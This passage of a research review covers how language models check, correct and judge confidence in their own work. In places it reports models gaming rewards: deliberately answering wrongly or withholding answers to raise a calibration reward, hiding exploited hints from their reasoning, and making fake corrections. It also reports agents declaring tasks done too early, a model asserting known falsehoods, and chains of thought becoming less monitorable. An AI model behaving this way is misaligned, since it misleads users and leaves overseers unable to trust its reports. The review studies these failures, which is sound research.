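| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

Telling these models where the mistake was helped more than warning them about it, so finding the mistake was a major obstacle. But even when they were told the location, they failed to repair most of the damage. Memory was a further limit, since the models could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took over 25 steps after the mistake, the relevant screenshot was no longer visible, and no model recovered a single run without help.

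These recovery rates understate what the strongest models can do, because Hu and colleagues started only from failed runs. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, and any mistakes it repaired during those runs don't appear in the table. The remaining failures are probably the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in three older models. The most accurate, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors without outside feedback, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A model that rarely needs to correct itself can therefore still have a low correction rate.

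Hu and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to training on clean, successful demonstrations. They tested this explanation on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Fine-tuning it on more clean demonstrations raised its success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery raised the success rate to 24.5% and the recovery rate to 10.33%. Both methods train by imitation, so the results don't show what an outcome reward would have done. Zhu and colleagues' agents, which learned from a reward for finishing the task, became better at recovering from planted errors. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the model makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded if it repairs them in time.

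### Deciding when to stop

A model that checks its work also has to decide when to stop. It can overthink by continuing when further work no longer helps, or give up too early on an approach that would have succeeded. An agent can similarly declare a task finished before it is.

Rewarding correct answers does little to discourage overthinking, because the reward does not depend on how many tokens the model uses. Training therefore does not discourage a check that never changes the answer, unless the check makes the model reach the length limit before it answers.

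The standard formula for GRPO can even encourage long responses, as Liu, Chen and colleagues showed, because it divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token in a 1,000-token answer receives a penalty of 0.001, while each token in a 10,000-token answer receives only 0.0001. Among right answers, short ones receive more reinforcement per token. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer during training. Growth in response length is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reflect.

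In *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues found that eight models allocated reflection poorly. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where their first answers were more often wrong. The researchers then built an external rule that stops reflection once plausible candidate answers have appeared. It saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%, which suggests that much of the reflection was unnecessary but some of it helped.

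In extreme cases, a model hardly stops reflecting. When Kou and colleagues ran the trained OLMo-3 with less random token sampling, it wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens, and 29.1% of its responses hit the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model.

Models also give up on checks too soon. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through chains of thought, describes models that begin to question a step, then resume their reasoning before deciding whether the step is correct. It also describes fake corrections, where the model edits the text but carries on with the original faulty logic. The evidence that models abandon whole approaches too soon is less direct. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy after changes of strategy. This could mean that models gave up on good methods, or that they switched only when they were already struggling.

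Agents can find it especially hard to recover from stopping too early. Hu and colleagues found that errors about when to stop caused 23.5% of the failures they analysed. Some agents declared the task complete too soon, and others repeated the same actions until they ran out of steps. When the models took over immediately after such an error, they recovered in only 2 of 86 cases, even with a hint about where the error was. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct in isolation, so the last step often gave the agent no sign that anything was wrong. To stop at the right moment without outside feedback, a model needs a good estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right.

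## Confidence and knowing what one does not know

A model's confidence in its answers can be accurate in one sense and useless in another. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

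| Confidence the model states | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on its 60 right answers, 85% on its 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

To compute the expected calibration error, one groups the answers by stated confidence, measures the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration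 and discrimination, and lower is better.

A model that knows only that it is right 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by stating 60% for every answer, but its confidence would not help it decide which answers to check. A model that states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and anyone who knew this pattern could treat "85%" as a sign of error. Monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense concerns how work on a particular problem is going, so it requires this ability to separate right from wrong answers, called discrimination. Calibration matters when a model has to compare its chance of being right with a fixed standard, for instance to decide whether to answer at all.

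### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and an abstention scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. As long as the list of plausible answers is finite and includes a right one, at least one answer has some chance of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

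When only correct answers earn reward, GRPO can train a model to guess rather than abstain. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a hard question, abstaining in eight and guessing in eight, and that one guess is right and seven are wrong. The right guess has an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the other fifteen attempts has an advantage of −0.26. The average advantage is therefore +0.26 for guesses and −0.26 for abstentions, so training makes guessing more common.

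If each wrong answer incurs a penalty L, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is 1, 75% if it is 3, and 90% if it is 9. With a penalty of 1, the 10% guess now loses 0.8 on average.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular ones, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will favour guessing,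 even if the training reward did not.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof concerns calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities for pieces of text match how often such text occurs. Such a model can still state a false birthday without any sign of doubt.

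### Abstention after reasoning training

Some questions have no right answer to guess. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight, the best response is to ask for the weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing information, false premises or no known answer. They made some by deleting the background information from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

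Training for reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary chat models they were made from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 24%, including on maths and science, although the reasoning models were better at answerable problems. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

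This comparison is only indirect evidence about outcome rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating the reasoning of other models. Tulu 3, the project that gave RLVR its name, provides a more direct test because its developers released the model after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing background. They found that the RLVR stage then reduced it, and suggest that a clear-cut reward for right answers teaches a model to give definite answers. The RLVR problems all had answers, so training never rewarded the model for abstaining.

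The reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers. This looks like monitoring without control, but the doubts were not very precise. When the researchers counted them as abstentions, the models also "abstained" on more questions that they could have answered, especially s1.1, which tends to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, so part of the failure lay in their default behaviour rather than in what they could recognise.

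### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it also depends on how confident the model says it is. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

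reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. For an answer that has a 0.3 chance of being right, the average reward depends on the stated confidence as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero when q equals p. A score that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one is called a proper scoring rule. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most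 likely to be right and stating its true probability.

RLCR does not reward abstaining over guessing. If the grader treats "I don't know" as wrong, that response earns 0 with a stated confidence of 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.01 on average. But the guess now comes with a stated confidence, so a user can disregard any answer whose confidence is too low for their purpose.

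Some proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score, for example, replaces the squared term with ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest confidence still gives the highest expected score for any given answer, but an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to 0 scores about 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right answers would shrink this range but not eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even if the reward were 5 instead of 1, a deliberately wrong answer would beat one with a 1% chance of being right. The squared error never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough to offset it.

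RLCR is still outcome-based training. The answer and the stated confidence are both part of the final output, and the reward does not depend on the reasoning or the analysis of uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues' premise that the loss covers outputs and not reasoning therefore also holds for RLCR. RLCR changes the output by adding the model's estimate of its own chance of success, which a program can score.

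### How well the reward works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions about general knowledge, common sense, science and maths. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right:

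| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

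The RLVR model's stated confidence was uninformative. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63.0% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. These match the RLVR model's errors in the table, and an AUROC of 0.50 also fits a model that states much the same confidence every time. RLVR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from the base model's 0.53, but apparently only because the model was right more often. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to RLVR, since the researchers asked the model to state its confidence during testing without having trained it to do so.

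RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also raised discrimination above chance, so the model had learned to do more than report its average accuracy as its confidence. On the other question sets, its calibration error was about half the base model's but still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher elsewhere, which means the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

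The improvement came mostly from the reward, not the written analysis, so prompting a model to think about its uncertainty is a poor substitute for rewarding it when its confidence is accurate. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip its analysis of uncertainty, and the RLVR model's error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when they told it to write one.

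Confidence can also guide which answer to use. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. An external voting procedure chose the final answer, so the model did the monitoring but not the control.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

RLCR's guarantee depends on the balance between its two terms. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested training with the Brier score alone and no reward for right answers. Under this reward, honest confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Being certainly wrong is much easier,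 because the model could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to be wrong, and its accuracy after training was close to zero on all four datasets. On easy maths problems it was 0.03%, compared with 95% after training with an ordinary reward for right answers.

Doubling the weight of the squared error in RLCR's reward has a subtler effect. The average reward for honest confidence becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model should try only the questions that it will probably get right. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, the accuracy figures were:

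| | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, so it must have had some way to identify the questions it was likely to get wrong. It had learned a form of metacognitive control that increased its reward rather than helping the user.

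The same flawed reward, with its double weighting, destroyed accuracy on one set of maths problems but left it almost unchanged on another. A sound reward can also lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues devised one that meets all their conditions but punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. On easy problems from the harder maths set, training with it gave only 33% accuracy, against 53% with an ordinary reward. The theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

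Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues' results suggest. They trained three models on maths and tested them on several sets of maths problems. Compared with RLVR, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved in all three.

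Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model state one confidence in its answer and another in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy (4.6 of the 7.4 points in the Llama model) and lowered the calibration error further. On questions unlike the training problems, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.48 after RLVR, 0.22 after RLCR and 0.17 after RL-ARC.

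However, RL-ARC does not check the model's reasoning, so a lucky answer can still mislead the model. Suppose it reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. It gets the most reward by stating full confidence in both its answer and its reasoning, and would lose reward if it said its reasoning was probably invalid. If the training set contained many fractions on which this method fails, the model would learn to state low confidence in it. Its confidence in its reasoning would then reflect how often the method had produced right answers in training, which indicates soundness only if the training problems are varied enough. Lee and Lee report that the model's confidence in its reasoning came to match the quality of that reasoning more closely, but a language model judged the quality, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

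### What the confidence responds to

A model cannot directly check whether its answer is right, so its confidence must depend on something else, possibly the consistency of its answers. A model often gives different answers to the same question when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the two responses inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The remaining wrong answers were ones where the model had judged its two responses consistent.

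Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested whether a trained model's confidence follows its accuracy or its consistency. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without a chain of thought. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency was a measure of how concentrated its probabilities were, from 0 if it spread them evenly to 1 if it put everything on one option:

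consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities ÷ largest possible entropy)

The researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The model received the correct figure for each training question and learned to match it, so this was not reinforcement learning. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 on new topics afterwards. Part of the increase may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers read confidence from the models' written statements before training and from their internal activations afterwards.

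The 0.73 conceals an important failure. Suppose that a question has four options and that A is right:

| | A (right) | B | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The model has no idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| The model reliably picks the same wrong option | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

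Confidence that followed how consistently a model gives the same answer would correctly be low when the model is guessing, but it would be as high for a consistent mistake as for a consistently right answer. Yax and colleagues found this pattern on medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), but on many questions it scored lower than that because it kept choosing the same wrong option, often with high confidence.

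On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were much more like the training questions than the medical ones were. On science and medical questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence went back to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from anything in the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

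Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to an outside observer's knowledge of someone's record, because the model learns from its training results which kinds of question it answers well or badly. They compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on how settled its own answer is. On this view, the consistency signal is closer to monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense. It is less accurate than the accuracy signal on familiar questions, but it is the one that carries over to new subjects. They note that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than the accuracy. A model may be unable to detect from the inside that a belief it holds firmly is false.

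This limits what a reward for calibration can teach. If a model reliably picks the same wrong option, every attempt in its GRPO group is wrong, and an ordinary outcome reward provides no learning signal. RLCR could still teach the model to be less confident on that question, because a wrong answer earns −0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and −0.81 at 0.9. But if the results from Yax and colleagues extend to reinforcement learning, the reduced confidence would generalise only to similar questions. Their experiments leave open whether a chain of thought would help. A model might discover that it has misremembered a formula by deriving it, but it can't check a birthday that way.

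### Recent frontier models

The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Kalai and colleagues tested newer ones, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, by stating the scoring rule alongside each SimpleQA question. All four abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers increased. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They could control whether they answered, but they overestimated how often they would be right.

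The most recent models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy separately from hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance. According to the company's *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, came first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. A model that knows more facts than others is evidently not always better at recognising which facts it doesn't know.

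A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, so a low rate alone does not show good discrimination. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72. The more knowledgeable model has a hallucination rate of 50% and the other 10%, although they give almost the same number of wrong answers. The Gemini results show that a leading model can usually avoid answering when it would be wrong, but to judge its discrimination one also needs to know how many right answers it withholds.

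Developers now treat this behaviour as a training goal in its own right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucination among the model's core training objectives and reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. However, Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims that it knew to be false. Such a model may recognise that a statement is false and assert it anyway, so a false statement would not mean that its monitoring had failed.

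## Finding out which strategy a model used

To find out which strategy a model used to produce an answer, researchers read its chain of thought, examine the activity inside the network, and change the problem to see how this affects the answer. They use these methods because neither a correct answer nor a written "let me check" shows what the model did.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

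Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. One test is to cut the reasoning short. If the model would give the same answer after the first line as after the whole chain of thought, the later lines did not produce the answer.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turn this test into a measure called causal importance. They stop a chain of T tokens after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain, then:

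causal importance = [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] ÷ T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. In these invented examples, the probability of the final answer jumps at some point from 10% to 90%, a divergence of 0.53 using base-2 logarithms.

| When the jump happens | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| Before the chain begins | 0 |
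| One fifth of the way through | 0.11 |
| Four fifths of the way through | 0.42 |

A low score can mean that the model had its answer before it wrote anything, or that it worked the answer out quickly and used the rest of the chain for checks that changed nothing.

Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, concerns whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then ask another model, GPT-4o mini, which answer the reasoning leads to. They ask once with the original question in view and once without it:

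sufficiency = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they do not

If the reasoning is complete, a reader who has it gains nothing from also seeing the question. This test is lenient, because a chain of reasoning can pass with some steps missing. A chain can also be sufficient without affecting the model's answer, as when a model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4 and then writes out a proper division.

Yu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks. When they trained a small Llama model the same way, its chain of thought for one number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from a placeholder in its instructions.

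Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance also rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This may be because the model could not solve such problems without writing out the steps.

To test whether the model needed its written reasoning on the other tasks, the researchers trained it again with instructions to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that answered immediately did about 5 percentage points better on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the version that reasoned in writing did 18 points better. Outcome-based training thus tended to preserve written reasoning where it earned reward, but did nothing to stop it from deteriorating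 elsewhere. A low score on either measure shows that the chain of thought is poor evidence of the model's strategy, not that the strategy is unsound.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, but not on the answers, before the usual outcome-based training. They tried this on eight tasks for which causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero. With 512 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result when they primed Llama with examples of checking and backtracking. In both cases, the model could use a way of reasoning that it rarely produced unaided.

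The other remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

Rewarding either measure, which makes the training process-based, generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model rewarded for its visible reasoning can also learn to satisfy the scorer, for instance by copying the question into its chain so that a reader no longer needs to see the question. But the gains in sufficiency remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question. However, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes experiments in which combined rewards for correctness and faithfulness seemed to cancel each other out, and the model learned little.

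### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit another important influence on it. To test for omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

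Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Outcome-based training made a model more faithful, but the improvement was modest and levelled off. When a model learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

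If training favours only steps that raise the success rate, as in Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, the improvement might level off. Writing out a calculation may help a model reach the right answer, so training favours it. But a model that would choose the hinted option anyway gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracked a similar process during training on arithmetic problems with hints that were often right. The model increasingly adopted the hinted answer even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned the hint. Accuracy levelled off at around 75%, about what a model would score by always following the hint, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether the model was doing the arithmetic.

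Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 open models, all trained partly with reinforcement learning. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rates depend partly on how responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

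The chain of thought may be becoming less informative for the strongest models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability can leave more of its reasoning out of the chain of thought and still succeed. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less able to detect problems from it.

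*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. In one example, a model is asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasons that the coin will probably sink and answers no. With a professor's hint, it reasons that the flowing mercury will carry the coin and answers yes, without mentioning the professor. If the hint changed the argument and the argument then produced the answer, the chain is accurate but incomplete. The omission still matters for judging whether the model's strategy is sound, because a strategy of arguing for whatever a professor favours will fail whenever the professor is wrong.

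### What probes can detect

Probes, which are simple classifiers of a network's activations, can reveal information that a chain of thought leaves out. A common kind estimates the probability that an attempt contains an error:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one token, w gives a weight to each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the model unchanged.

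In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict which option each model would eventually choose. They compared the probes with another model that read only the text so far. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the choice from the beginning, long before it could be predicted from the text. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's choice became predictable from the activations and from the text at nearly the same rate.

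One easy question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice with over 90% confidence, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Stopping the model whenever the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of its tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of its accuracy. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe initially predicted an answer that was right for an older version. When the version number came up in the model's chain of thought, the probe's prediction changed.

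Findings from Boppana and colleagues bear on whether backtracking is real monitoring or only reflective wording. They found backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in 4.5% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on ordinary easy questions, but in 2.0% of steps when the probe had been at least 90% confident throughout. They conclude that such moments reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference is consistent with that, but the model still wrote some of them when its choice was apparently settled. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent link between when the model wrote that it was reconsidering and when its internal prediction changed.

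Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used probes to look for signs of error. On 200 new maths problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. In four other models tested on new problems, the probe's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85.

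In a smaller sample, a probe predicted failure from the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that read the text of that step reached only 0.59. The researchers describe this as hidden awareness of errors, but the model may not have made an error by the end of its first step. The probe could instead be detecting that the problem is hard.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem helps to show whether the probe detects error or only difficulty. The probe's average score for error was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-3B's wrong attempts and 0.28 for its right ones, so it detected more than difficulty. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, at 0.50 against 0.45. There was no significant difference in the only reasoning model tested, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. Bangera and Gupta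 provide more direct evidence about outcome-based training. Their probes on OLMo-2-1B detected planted errors about equally well throughout RLVR.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- Pushing the activations away from the direction associated with error changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
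- Asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking them to revise only the wrong answers raised it by 1.
- Blending in activations from a correct attempt, in equal proportions, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the network contains information that monitoring could use, but control does not seem to act on it. The experiments do not fully establish this. The blended activations made the output incoherent, which mainly shows that the blend damaged the model. They also did not train a model to act on the signal, and acknowledge that such training might work where their interventions failed.

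### Tracing a computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify the steps of a model's computation, then test the proposed steps by altering the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A network's neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network to imitate the original using 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output.

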